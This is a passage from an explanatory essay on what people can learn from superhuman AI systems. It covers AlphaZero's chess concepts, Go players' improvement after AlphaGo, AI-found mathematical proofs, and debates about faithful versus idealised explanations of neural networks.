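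The study also had no control group. The players might have learned only to look for unnatural moves, which would help on any puzzle chosen because AlphaZero's answer is surprising. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but think players of this standard already search for such moves and so would be hard to prime. Their experiment with the student network is a reason to take the possibility seriously, because training on one concept's positions also made the student better at random positions. A second set of puzzles, based on concepts the players had not studied, would have helped show whether they had learned the concepts or only to look for unnatural moves. The 2023 version also thanks Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, for taking part, and he had already studied AlphaZero closely as an author of the 2022 study.

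The result supports limited conclusions about machine-only concepts in general, because the players saw only concepts that a neural network could learn from examples. Any that were too alien to teach this way would already have been removed. The 97.6% figure can't be used to estimate how many were too alien, because the candidates also included known ideas and ones that applied to a single position. The study therefore provides evidence that some of what AlphaZero knows is just beyond current human play and that the best players can learn it, but it doesn't show how much is further beyond.

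### Lessons without descriptions

The grandmasters saw positions and AlphaZero's lines without a description of any concept, so they had to work out what the examples had in common. Chess teachers often use puzzles the same way, but they can usually name the theme.

Schut and colleagues found it difficult to label these concepts without oversimplifying them. They describe one as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board". They describe the concept with the bishop as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. A player who had only this description would be unlikely to find the bishop's detour to g5. The examples worked better, at least for that grandmaster, because they contained details that the description left out.

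To learn more about the concepts, the researchers linked their directions to those of concepts with human names. The concept involving the bishop was connected to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. These links show which named concepts it is related to, but not how it differs from them.

Teaching by example also makes it hard to check what somebody has learned. A player who finds AlphaZero's move may have learned the same concept, or may have learned a simpler rule that works on the test puzzles, as some participants did with the social media feeds. Four new puzzles per concept are too few to tell which. The experiment therefore measures behavioural faithfulness at most, and only in positions similar to the examples.

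### Putting engine moves into words

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, began with descriptions that people could read and tested how well they carried over to new positions. Their explanations consist of motifs, which are yes/no properties of a position, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". A language model writes each motif as a short computer program, so anyone can check whether it holds in any position.

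The researchers chose 100 positions from master games in which the best move kept a modest advantage and a weaker one lost it. Stockfish 18, a much newer and stronger version of the engine, then played on from both moves to produce three groups of positions:

- positives, which follow the best move and keep the advantage;
- negatives, which follow the weaker move;
- nearby negatives, which follow the best move until a later mistake loses the advantage.

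The language model was given four positives and four negatives and tried to find motifs that were true of the positives and false of the negatives. Press and Golubev then tested each motif on eight new positions from each group, and also on nearby negatives. A motif's generalisation score is the lowest of its three accuracies, so a motif that is right about every positive and negative but wrong about every nearby negative scores zero. The nearby negatives help identify motifs that describe an irrelevant detail. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the positives from the negatives, but it was also true of a nearby negative, where the advantage had gone.

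When the researchers simply asked language models for general chess ideas, most answers failed in this way. For example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 proposed checking whether the white queen was on d1 and the black queen on a5. Its average score was 3.1%.

The paper's own method, BinProp, builds a collection of motifs before it explains any particular move. In each of 100 rounds, a language model proposes a motif, and a program measures how often it is true in 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. Being ahead in material, for example, is true in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps motifs with a gap of more than one percentage point, unless they overlap too much with a better one. To explain a move, it chooses up to three motifs that fit the example positions and have a large gap, and a language model turns them into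 sentences. With BinProp, Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%, the highest of the eight language models tested. Each model's average score rose, though one gain was small enough to be due to chance.

Even 29.6% is low, since random guessing would be right about half the time in each group, and the lowest of the three accuracies would average about 35%. Real motifs can do worse because they tend to give similar positions the same answer, so they are often wrong about a whole group at once. The scores are useful for comparing methods, but a method could in principle raise its score by producing motifs that give more erratic answers. Complicated rules might do this, and 19 of Fable 5's 20 motifs combine several ideas. However, Claude Opus 5 scored almost as well, at 29.1%, and 20 of its 30 motifs contain only one idea.

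A yes/no answer can also hide a lot of complexity. Fable 5's motif "Positional edge at level material", for example, depends on the mobility of the pieces, pressure on the enemy king, passed pawns, open files, the shelter around the king and having both bishops. It also requires that none of the player's own pieces be loose. Someone told only that the motif is true would not know which of these mattered. BinProp's written explanations help by picking out the facts that made the motif true in that position.

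### What the motifs explain

Fifteen chess masters compared BinProp's explanations with those from direct prompting, without knowing which was which. They made 232 choices. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Questions | Preferred BinProp | Preferred the explanation with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| All | 59.9% [48.5, 70.9] | 60.8% [49.8, 71.5] |
| At least 75% of players agreed | 66.9% [49.6, 82.8] | 68.4% [51.4, 84.0] |
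| All players agreed | 74.6% [48.4, 94.7] | 77.5% [52.9, 95.2] |

All three intervals for BinProp include 50%, so the masters may have had no real preference for it. The higher percentages in the lower rows don't necessarily mean a stronger preference. If each player independently had a 60% chance of choosing BinProp, three players who all agreed would have chosen it 77% of the time. The study measured which explanation seemed better to the masters, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

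Press and Golubev also ran a more objective test. They drew sets of ten motifs and fitted a weight to each motif so that the sum of the weights predicted Stockfish's evaluation of a position. They then took pairs of continuations from the same position, one after Stockfish's best move and one after a weaker move, and counted how often the motifs gave the better continuation a higher score. Sets with higher generalisation scores matched Stockfish's ranking more often, with a correlation of 0.66.

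This is evidence that the generalisation score tracks useful chess knowledge, but it doesn't show that ten motifs can replace the engine. A correlation shows that agreement rises with the score, but not how high the agreement gets. The evaluator's only input is ten yes/no answers, so it can produce at most 1,024 different values and must give the same value to any two positions with the same answers, however differently Stockfish rates them. The researchers also used Stockfish to choose and play out the continuations, which is most of the work in finding a good move.

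Press and Golubev say that their score doesn't measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's reasoning. BinProp doesn't use Stockfish's internal workings, and the score gives no credit for using them. If BinProp explains a move by king safety, that may be a good reason to play it even if nothing in Stockfish corresponds to the idea. An earlier method, which based its commentary on concepts that probes had found inside another chess engine, Leela Chess Zero, scored 5.1%. The researchers had to translate that commentary into code before scoring it, which may have lowered its score.

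The same approach raised the average scores of all eight language models in Go. In draughts it helped seven of them, but Fable 5 scored higher with direct prompting (35.5%) than with this approach (24.1%).

### Go professionals after AlphaGo

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished commentators, and AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a person would play it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes how Go programs have since become a standard tool for serious study. Their widespread use offers a much larger test of what people can learn from a superhuman model than four grandmasters can.

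Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used KataGo to compare the player's chance of winning with the chance after the program's own choice. By this measure, the quality of professional play barely changed for 66 years and then improved markedly after 2016.

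Professionals also began to play new moves earlier in the game. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence never seen in earlier games. After AlphaGo, that move began to come earlier, even though it should come later as records accumulate. New moves also became better. Before AlphaGo, they scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the researchers' quality index, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game, compared with only 0.09 points lower afterwards.

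Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had just memorised the programs' moves by looking at cases where memory would not help. The professionals' moves improved even when they differed from KataGo's choice, as about 60% did. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21, and so did moves made just after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line. Memorisation can't account for all of this, although players could still have memorised local patterns that recur in many games.

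Using KataGo to measure players' improvement is problematic, however, because players who study with programs like it will come to share its evaluations, including any mistaken ones. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor. Most of the measured improvement is probably still real, because when the evaluations of a program far stronger than people differ from theirs, the program's are usually right.

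There is also some evidence that access to the programs caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* summarises a study of Go players in the Korean Army, who could not use the new programs. They did not improve significantly, while comparable players with access did.

### More entangled positions

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found that better moves came with a change in the kind of game people played. They treated each position as a network whose nodes are groups of stones and areas that neither side yet controls. To find the links, they repeatedly placed an extra stone at random and had KataGo predict who would end up owning each part of the board. Two nodes are strongly linked if their predicted ownership tends to change together. Links weaken with distance and also depend on the size of the contested area and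 on how many liberties a group has.

The researchers measured the "tension" of a position by the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, a number that grows when many parts of the board depend on one another. Two groups joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, and three groups all linked to each other at that strength have a tension of 2. When tension is low, players can work out each fight separately. When it is high, one move can affect several fights at once, so players have to consider them together, which is difficult because of the limits of working memory.

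In professional Go games from 1980 to 2026, tension was roughly stable until 2007, began to rise after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Tension in modern professional games is close to that in games played by Leela Zero, a program modelled on AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo's influence could explain only part of this trend, because the rise began eight years before its match with Lee Sedol. Cerioli and colleagues point out that an earlier generation of Go programs was improving at that time, but other changes in professional Go could also have started the trend.

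High tension alone isn't a sign of skill. Beginners' games have the most, because beginners fight at close quarters and leave many weak groups, and it falls as amateurs improve. Cerioli and colleagues distinguish this tension from that of skilled play by the distance between successive moves and the number of captured stones. On these measures, modern professionals are close to the programs and far from beginners. But the paper's title is somewhat generous, because although people have learned to enter more complicated positions, professionals still make more errors as fights accumulate in the middle of the game, whereas the programs' error rates stay low.

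### Learning from a program without an explanation

None of these changes required anyone to explain how a Go program works. A player can enter a game into KataGo, see where the estimated chance of winning drops, and try other moves to find out why. The program can evaluate as many positions as the player likes and show the moves it predicts will follow, but the player has to supply the reasons, using existing Go concepts or forming new ones. Two players could draw different lessons from the same session and both improve.

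The two studies of Go also measured only how people play. Shin and colleagues didn't ask professionals to predict KataGo's moves or describe its methods, and Cerioli and colleagues compared the structure of positions, not the reasoning that led to them. A player can adopt a program's style for reasons unrelated to how the program arrived at it.

Games make it unusually easy to learn from a superhuman program, because the rules are exact, the program can evaluate any move, and players soon find out whether a new idea wins. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as a rare example of machines' discoveries changing how people solve problems.

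Studying with Go programs also did not give professionals a reliable understanding of how the programs play. Professionals had studied with superhuman programs for about five years, and were playing measurably better as a result, before researchers exposed KataGo's weakness with large rings of stones in 2022.

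## When AI makes a discovery in mathematics or science

A Go program outputs a move and leaves people to work out the reasons. A model that proves a theorem outputs reasons too, because a proof is an argument that a trained reader can check step by step. But someone who wants an explanation of a machine's discovery may be asking about any of three things:

- the result: why the theorem is true, or why the pattern holds in nature;
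- the route: how the model came upon it, including what it tried and abandoned;
- the model: what in its weights and activations made it able to find it.

An explanation of a model's result doesn't have to be faithful to the model. Students learn Pythagoras's theorem without knowing how anyone first thought of it, and a proof is right or wrong whoever wrote it. People can therefore replace a model's proof with a simpler proof of the same theorem, but they learn nothing about the model by doing so.

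### Proofs that people could build on

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem gives a list of conditions on n yes/no variables, each involving at most three of them, and asks whether any setting of the variables meets every condition. Trying all the settings takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2 to the power of some fixed fraction of n. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

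2^O(n log log n / √(log n)),

where O hides a constant factor. For large enough n, the exponent is smaller than any fixed fraction of n.

The number of variables, n, must be very large before there is any gain over trying every assignment. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore the constant, the exponent is still n for 65,536 variables, and it falls to n/2 when n has 78 digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes that neither company intended anyone to run its algorithm.

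The same paper describes Anthropic's method in a few lines. The algorithm writes the number of solutions as a sum of products over the nodes of a graph and evaluates the sum level by level. Each level squares the number of nodes and shrinks the exponent by a constant factor. Squaring a number doubles its logarithm, so it takes about log log n levels to reach n nodes, and a factor of 1/√2 per level would account for the √(log n) in the formula. A reader who follows this can see roughly where the speed comes from without reading the proof.

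The same method can also count how many settings meet exactly j of the conditions, for every number j, again without needing exponential time. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* points out that this refutes another assumption, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis. That already followed from either company's refutation, but neither company's paper had stated it. Using a method in a new way is better evidence of understanding it than claiming to understand it, because a new use requires seeing what the method depends on.

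People also built on an AI model's proof about a question posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. As Quanta Magazine (2026) reports, the model used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the question. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and related techniques solved other important problems within days.

The details of the Exponential Time Hypothesis's refutation were useful as well. Hundreds of results, perhaps thousands, had relied on the hypothesis to show that some other problem was hard. Brunner and colleagues found that many of them survive almost unchanged under a weaker assumption from 1990, which rules out only exponents such as n^0.99, whose power is a fixed amount below 1. The new algorithms don't contradict this assumption, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99. For finding a tour that visits every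 point of a network drawn without crossings, for example, the refuted hypothesis ruled out exponents that grow more slowly than √n, and the weaker assumption still rules out n^0.49. Researchers can't use the weaker assumption to distinguish exponents that differ only by a logarithm, as they could with the refuted one. Someone who knew only that the hypothesis was false could not have worked out how little had to change.

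### Proofs that take longer to digest

Sometimes people simplify a result without understanding the model's proof. A computer scientist posed an open problem in 2015. The same computer scientist's blog post, *Even more on AI and math*, describes how a colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which produced a proof of more than seven pages after nearly an hour. The computer scientist works in that area but couldn't find the intuition behind the proof or keep all its notation in mind at once. Starting again proved easier, and the new proof takes two pages and establishes slightly more.

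This confirms that the theorem had a shorter explanation than the model's. But the shorter proof didn't come from condensing the longer one, and the person who posed the problem was unsure whether reading the model's proof had helped, beyond showing which answer to aim for. People also usually remember their own proofs more easily than other people's, as the post acknowledges, so another reader might notice less of a difference.

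Experts who accept that a proof is correct may still need a long time to understand it. In 2016, Henry Yuen proved a theorem about how the chance of winning falls when players who share quantum entanglement play many copies of a game at once. OpenAI's model later proved the much stronger version that Yuen had left open. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen recognises his own paper as the proof's starting point, but expects to need some time to understand the rest.

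OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, filled 166 pages. Two weeks after OpenAI announced it, the mathematician James Maynard told NPR that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano, another mathematician, thought the solution could advance the field after serious rewriting.

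The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, is far longer. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced it on 20 November 2026. It has 17.4 million lines of code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026), and is written in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step. The organisation that develops Lean ran the check and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Reading the proof at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take over 16 years.

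This is the clearest example of a proof that nobody could take in when it appeared. A readable proof may still exist, because the first proof found sets only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, and two weeks is little time to look for a better one. The proof's length also doesn't mean that it relies on machine-only concepts. The mathematician Ana Caraiani called it largely a victory of human mathematics because it builds on structures that people created, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article.

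The same article describes how the number theorist Dongryul Kim used a result without understanding its proof. In October, OpenAI had proved a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, and the result let Kim avoid several technical complications. He was glad to have the answer, but in late November he still did not know whether anyone understood the proof.

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. Kim's experience seems to contradict this, although Kim already understood the surrounding mathematics well enough to know what the theorem was good for. Answers alone can evidently be useful to people who know how to apply them, but the ideas in a proof may be useful more widely. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects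 that mathematicians could do many new things if they understood the ideas in the hundreds of papers that OpenAI had just released.

### How the model got there

Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, would have preferred a person to refute it. He told AFP for *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that people who solve a problem also share the thinking that led them to the solution, and that this thinking is often worth more than the solution.

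OpenAI announced ten mathematical results on 1 August 2026 and released a document in which a model reconstructs how the proofs came together, as Willison (2026) reports. The reconstruction draws on reasoning traces, the text the model wrote while working. OpenAI did not publish the traces, so readers can judge only whether the reconstruction is plausible. Willison also noted that OpenAI put the cost of each proof at under $2,000 but didn't reveal how many problems it had spent that much on without success. An account of how the proofs were found should include those failures, because an approach that works once in two attempts deserves more attention than one that works once in a thousand.

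Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that outside reviewers of the claimed refutation, including Impagliazzo and Paturi, asked for all the raw data, and that OpenAI agreed to publish it. Raw traces are better than a retelling, but the tests with planted cues showed that they can also omit what decided an answer.

Some of the ideas behind a discovery may also come from outside the model. The poser of the 2015 problem had tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro without success. O'Donnell suggested that the model first try to prove the problem NP-hard, which roughly means at least as hard as 3-SAT, and it succeeded on the first attempt. A reader couldn't tell from the seven-page proof alone how much this hint mattered.

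The model remains the least explained of the three. A simplified proof doesn't describe its weights or activations. Circuit tracing is slow even for short prompts, and ChatGPT worked on O'Donnell's prompt for nearly an hour. People can use the theorem without understanding the model, but this gap matters to anyone who wants to forecast what a model will solve next. The person who posed the problem had a second open problem that went unsolved, and the proof of the first doesn't explain why.

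### Patterns that come only as predictions

When a model produces a proof, a reader or a proof checker can test the argument without trusting the model. Many scientific models produce no argument to test. AlphaFold 2, a network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. A public database now holds predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, observes that such networks often predict accurately without the explicit theories that scientists have traditionally favoured.

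Older discovery programs produced the theory directly. Meta-DENDRAL, part of a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s, learned rules for interpreting mass spectra, which chemists use to work out the structure of molecules. BACON searched for equations that fitted numerical data and rediscovered forms of well-known scientific laws.

Researchers now try to recover patterns from trained networks. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) cites recent examples. Klein and colleagues (2026) used explanations of a model to identify traits of type 2 diabetes in sections of human pancreas. Pampari and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in DNA sequences that help control which stretches of DNA are accessible in a cell.

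To see how much a simple explanation of a network has captured, researchers can write it as a rule and test the rule without the network. How often the rule agrees with the network is a different measure from how often the rule is right. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 patients as sick or healthy and is right about 900 of them, and a one-line rule agrees with it on 850. Whenever the two disagree, one of them is right. If the network is right every time they disagree, the rule is right about only 750 patients. If the disagreements include all 100 of the network's mistakes, the rule is right about 950. The 85% agreement rate therefore can't show how much of the network's accuracy the rule has kept. A less faithful rule can even be better science if it leaves out something the network should not have used.

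### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

Networks do sometimes rely on things they should not. Oh and Jin discuss a 2021 study in which DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps, which are feature attributions drawn over an image, highlighted areas unrelated to disease, including the images' edges and the markers that show left and right. The maps were correct about the networks, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers helped to predict the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance on images from new hospitals.

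A test at other hospitals exposed this shortcut, but Oh and Jin argue that more tests of the same kind can't expose every shortcut. Suppose that in every hospital anyone can test, the way staff position patients for the X-ray always matches the diagnosis. A network that relies on the position will then make the same predictions as one that detects the disease. Researchers could distinguish the two networks with an X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, but by assumption no such patient turns up. They would have to create that X-ray by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everyone the same way. Either step requires knowledge about the disease and the images that neither the network nor its explanation supplies.

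Even a model that matched nature on every possible input could do so by different steps. A perfectly faithful explanation would describe the model's steps, which might not be nature's. According to Oh and Jin, this is because reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model, so neither comparison involves the structure of the phenomenon. Scientists can build known causes into a network's design, but then they have supplied the structure themselves. Oh and Jin conclude that explaining an accurate model can suggest how a phenomenon might work, provided there is outside support such as existing theory or a possible experiment, but can't by itself establish how the phenomenon does work.

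The conclusion is correct, but it applies to theories from any source, since a person's hypothesis also needs more support than its fit to the data already collected. Oh and Jin go too far in one respect, because they count counterfactual relations (what would happen if something changed) as part of a phenomenon's structure. If a model is right on inputs that include deliberate interventions, it has at least the effects of those interventions right, whatever its inner steps. Its explanation may still be wrong about the mechanism that produces those effects.

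Scientists can test some AI proposals without first having an explanation for them. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) mentions algorithms that proposed experiments which researchers at first dismissed as impossible and later validated.

### Explanations that have to improve performance

Donald Michie, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, suggested in 1988 that researchers judge a learning system by what people can do after learning from it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) describes his three levels. Weak machine learning improves with data but doesn't explain what it has learned. Strong machine learning also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. Ultra-strong machine learning must also make people measurably better at new problems than if they had studied examples on their own. AlphaFold 2 would be weak by this standard,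 and Meta-DENDRAL would be strong.

To apply the test, researchers randomly divide people into groups and calculate

effect of explanation = (average score of people who studied the machine's explanation) − (average score of people who studied only examples).

The effect has to be reliably above zero, and for some earlier systems it was. Their designers wrote templates by hand to turn a learned program into text and pictures. The resulting explanations taught people a winning strategy for a simple game and helped them rediscover merge sort, an efficient way to sort a list. The same line of research found that explanations do harm when following them takes more effort than solving the problem.

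Ai and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the hand-written templates. The task was to choose the best first test for finding the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. A good test divides the suspects as evenly as possible. If p is the smaller group's share of the suspects, the test is expected to yield

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit, two and six yields 0.81, and one and seven yields 0.54. The researchers scored people's choices this way, adjusted so that the best available test always scored 1.

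A learning system called Hopper found the strategy and expressed it as short logic programs. Language models translated the programs into plain English, and other language models graded the translations. The researchers read the highest-graded quarter and chose the final explanations, giving technical correctness priority over the grades. Some highly graded explanations made the critical error of ignoring the structure of the circuit.

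The team recruited 150 people and analysed the results of 144. Everyone practised on circuits with visual feedback. Forty people got no explanation, 62 read the explanations from the language models, and 42 read short ones written by experts. The two groups with explanations also saw highlights in their feedback. Each person then attempted 15 new problems of three kinds, and the same strategy works for all of them: five about circuits, five about finding a blockage in water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list.

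The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for pipes and 0.41 for lists). In an exploratory analysis, Ai and colleagues looked at the 56 people who had scored well on their first problem. On circuits, those with the experts' explanations did considerably better than those with none, by about one standard deviation, while those with the language models' explanations did not. The benefit of the experts' explanations needs confirming, because the groups in this analysis averaged fewer than 20 people and a single problem is a rough measure of ability.

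The grades did not predict how well the explanations would teach people. The language models that graded them preferred the machine-written explanations to the hand-written templates from the earlier studies, although those templates had taught people successfully. Ai and colleagues think the machine-written explanations were too long and detailed for the task, whereas the experts' were short and focused on the central rule. Unfaithfulness is a less likely cause, since the researchers had checked the explanations for errors and the strategy can be stated in one sentence. With groups of this size, however, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. It also used models from early 2025 or before, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so its results may not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026.

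To pass Michie's test, a proof must be readable, and people who study it must solve related problems better than those who don't. The work that followed the Erdős result suggests that some AI proofs would pass, but it had no control group, and neither did the study of chess grandmasters. A controlled trial could give some mathematicians a simplified proof and others only the statement of the theorem. Knowing the answer may account for some of the benefit, since the person who posed the 2015 problem gave up on the seven-page proof and then succeeded knowing little more than which answer was right.

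## Whether an incomplete explanation can still give understanding

An explanation that is false in places can still pass Michie's test. Engineers use Newton's laws to design bridges that stay up, although general relativity is more accurate. Philosophers, computer scientists and AI companies disagree about whether a simplified explanation of a neural network can succeed in the same way.

### Explanations as idealisations

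Babic and colleagues argued in 2021 that surrogate models offer only "ersatz understanding", because the reasons they give need not be the network's reasons. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, sets out this objection in four steps:

1. A surrogate model works differently from the network it imitates.
2. It sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't give significant understanding.
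4. Surrogate models therefore don't give significant understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models with both faults. Philosophers call the deliberate falsehoods in such models idealisations.

The standard example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas (R is a constant). The law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. As the philosopher Catherine Elgin points out, there are no such molecules. The van der Waals equation corrects for both falsehoods:

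(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

where a and b are constants measured for each gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 77 °C in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by about 0.3%. In a quarter of a litre, the ideal law gives a pressure about 40% higher than the corrected one. A chemist who knows this can use the simpler law where it works.

Some idealisations aid understanding as well as saving effort. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that haven't. To explain how this habit could evolve, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite, the bats reproduce asexually, and they interact only in pairs. All three assumptions are false, but the philosopher Angela Potochnik argues that they are needed because they remove complications that would otherwise hide the long-run benefit of sharing.

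Fleisher argues that LIME idealises a network in a similar way, by treating it as a short linear equation in which minor features have no influence. LIME showed in one case that a classifier was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. The linear equation described none of the classifier's steps, but a developer who read it could predict that the classifier would mistake a husky in snow for a wolf. In Fleisher's account, people understand why something happened if they accept an explanation and can use its information about causes, so this developer has some understanding.

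The comparison with science holds only if the omitted details don't matter to the reader's question and the reader knows that something has been omitted. In the four-input model from the first section, "the output is A" correctly identifies the input that usually decides the output, but it misleads anyone who wants to know what happens when B and C are both yes.

### When nobody knows which omissions matter

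Chemists know where the ideal gas law fails because people have measured real gases. By contrast, Go players explained KataGo's play in terms of liberties and live groups, and nobody knew that this explanation was incomplete. It left out the program's trouble with large rings of stones, a weakness that could decide a game.

Fleisher replies that scientists are in a similar position. They can understand subatomic particles and climate change only through models, which they trust because the predictions are good. Researchers who study networks even have an advantage, since they can run a network on any input they can construct, while nobody can rerun the evolution of bats. But they have to think of the right inputs, and years of good predictions about ordinary games did not reveal the problem with rings.

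Experiments on a network's parts can also mislead. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that a language model's outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, and that often no single one is indispensable. They compare the model to a jury that works in relays, where other jurors would have taken over from any group that stayed at home. If two mechanisms can each produce an answer alone, switching off either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. An explanation that left out both would omit everything that produces the answer.

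Many networks use neurons that turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive ones on unchanged. A simple network of this kind divides the space of possible inputs into regions and computes an exactly linear function within each. A linear explanation can therefore be true inside one region without showing where that region ends or what happens in the next. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that networks' competence is often spread over fragments that are reliable locally, rather than resting on a few general principles. If so, an explanation that works for one group of inputs is weak evidence about another group.

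Whether the second condition holds depends on the reader. Fleisher says that an obvious falsehood can act as a signal, because a competent user of the gas law sees that it ignores attraction between molecules and infers that attraction makes little difference. But a loan applicant looking at a bar chart of three features may not realise that the bank's model used any others. Different methods can also rank different features as the most important for the same output, and someone who sees only one chart won't know that they disagree. Fleisher acknowledges this disagreement and allows that successful uses may be rare for now, but sees no objection in principle.

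Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also notes that science has never required its models to be strictly true, and tries to separate legitimate idealisations from deceptive explanations. This is more useful than arguing about whether false explanations are acceptable in general. Some philosophers hold that the false parts of a model are merely convenient and that all the understanding comes from the true parts. Even on that view, the explanation of the wolf classifier succeeds, because its claim that the snow made the difference is true.

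### Replacing the model with one people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist whom Fleisher and Sullivan both try to answer, argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong". Rudin concluded that people should replace such models in high-stakes decisions with ones they can read, such as decision trees. A readable model is its own explanation, so the explanation can't differ from the model.

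This advice is easiest to follow when a readable model is just as accurate. Semenova, Rudin and Parr argue that one often exists, because many different models may fit the same data about equally well, and a large enough collection of good models is likely to include a simple one. Suppose a bank's best model correctly predicts repayment for 80% of 1,000 test applicants. Chance alone could easily move that figure by two percentage points either way, so the bank has little reason to prefer this model to a readable one that scores 79%. Repayment also depends on events that no application form records, such as a later illness, which limits how much more accurate even the best model can be.

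Fleisher agrees that people have strong reason to choose the readable model in such cases, and also holds that an explanation offered as a justification has to be true. If a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because of low income, low income must actually have driven the decision. An idealised explanation can meet this requirement if it correctly identifies the factor that mattered, but a high agreement rate across all applicants doesn't guarantee that it is right about this applicant.

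The case for readable models is weaker for data that doesn't come in tables. The columns of a loan table, such as income and debt, already mean something to people, but a single pixel means almost nothing. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Hendrycks and Hiscott in AI Frontiers, quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if simple rules could decide whether an image contained a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

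More recent evidence is mixed. The language model in *Sparse Transformer* (2026) predicted text as well as an ordinary model, and its neurons were much easier to label, so a model's parts can be made more readable without making it less accurate. But readable parts don't make the whole model readable. The chess engine Stockfish 8 evaluated positions with a formula that people had written, and it could outplay any person, but it chose its moves by searching millions of positions, which no reader could follow. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reported some progress on inherently interpretable models, but no sign that they would become cheap enough for the most capable systems.

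Rudin's advice is therefore strongest for decisions such as lending, where a readable model may perform as well or nearly as well. It is much less useful to someone who wants a superhuman Go program or translator, since nobody has a readable model that performs as well. People can also misread a readable model. In the experiments on apartment prices, people who could see exactly how a two-feature model worked were worse at correcting its largest mistakes.

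### Whether large networks can be compressed

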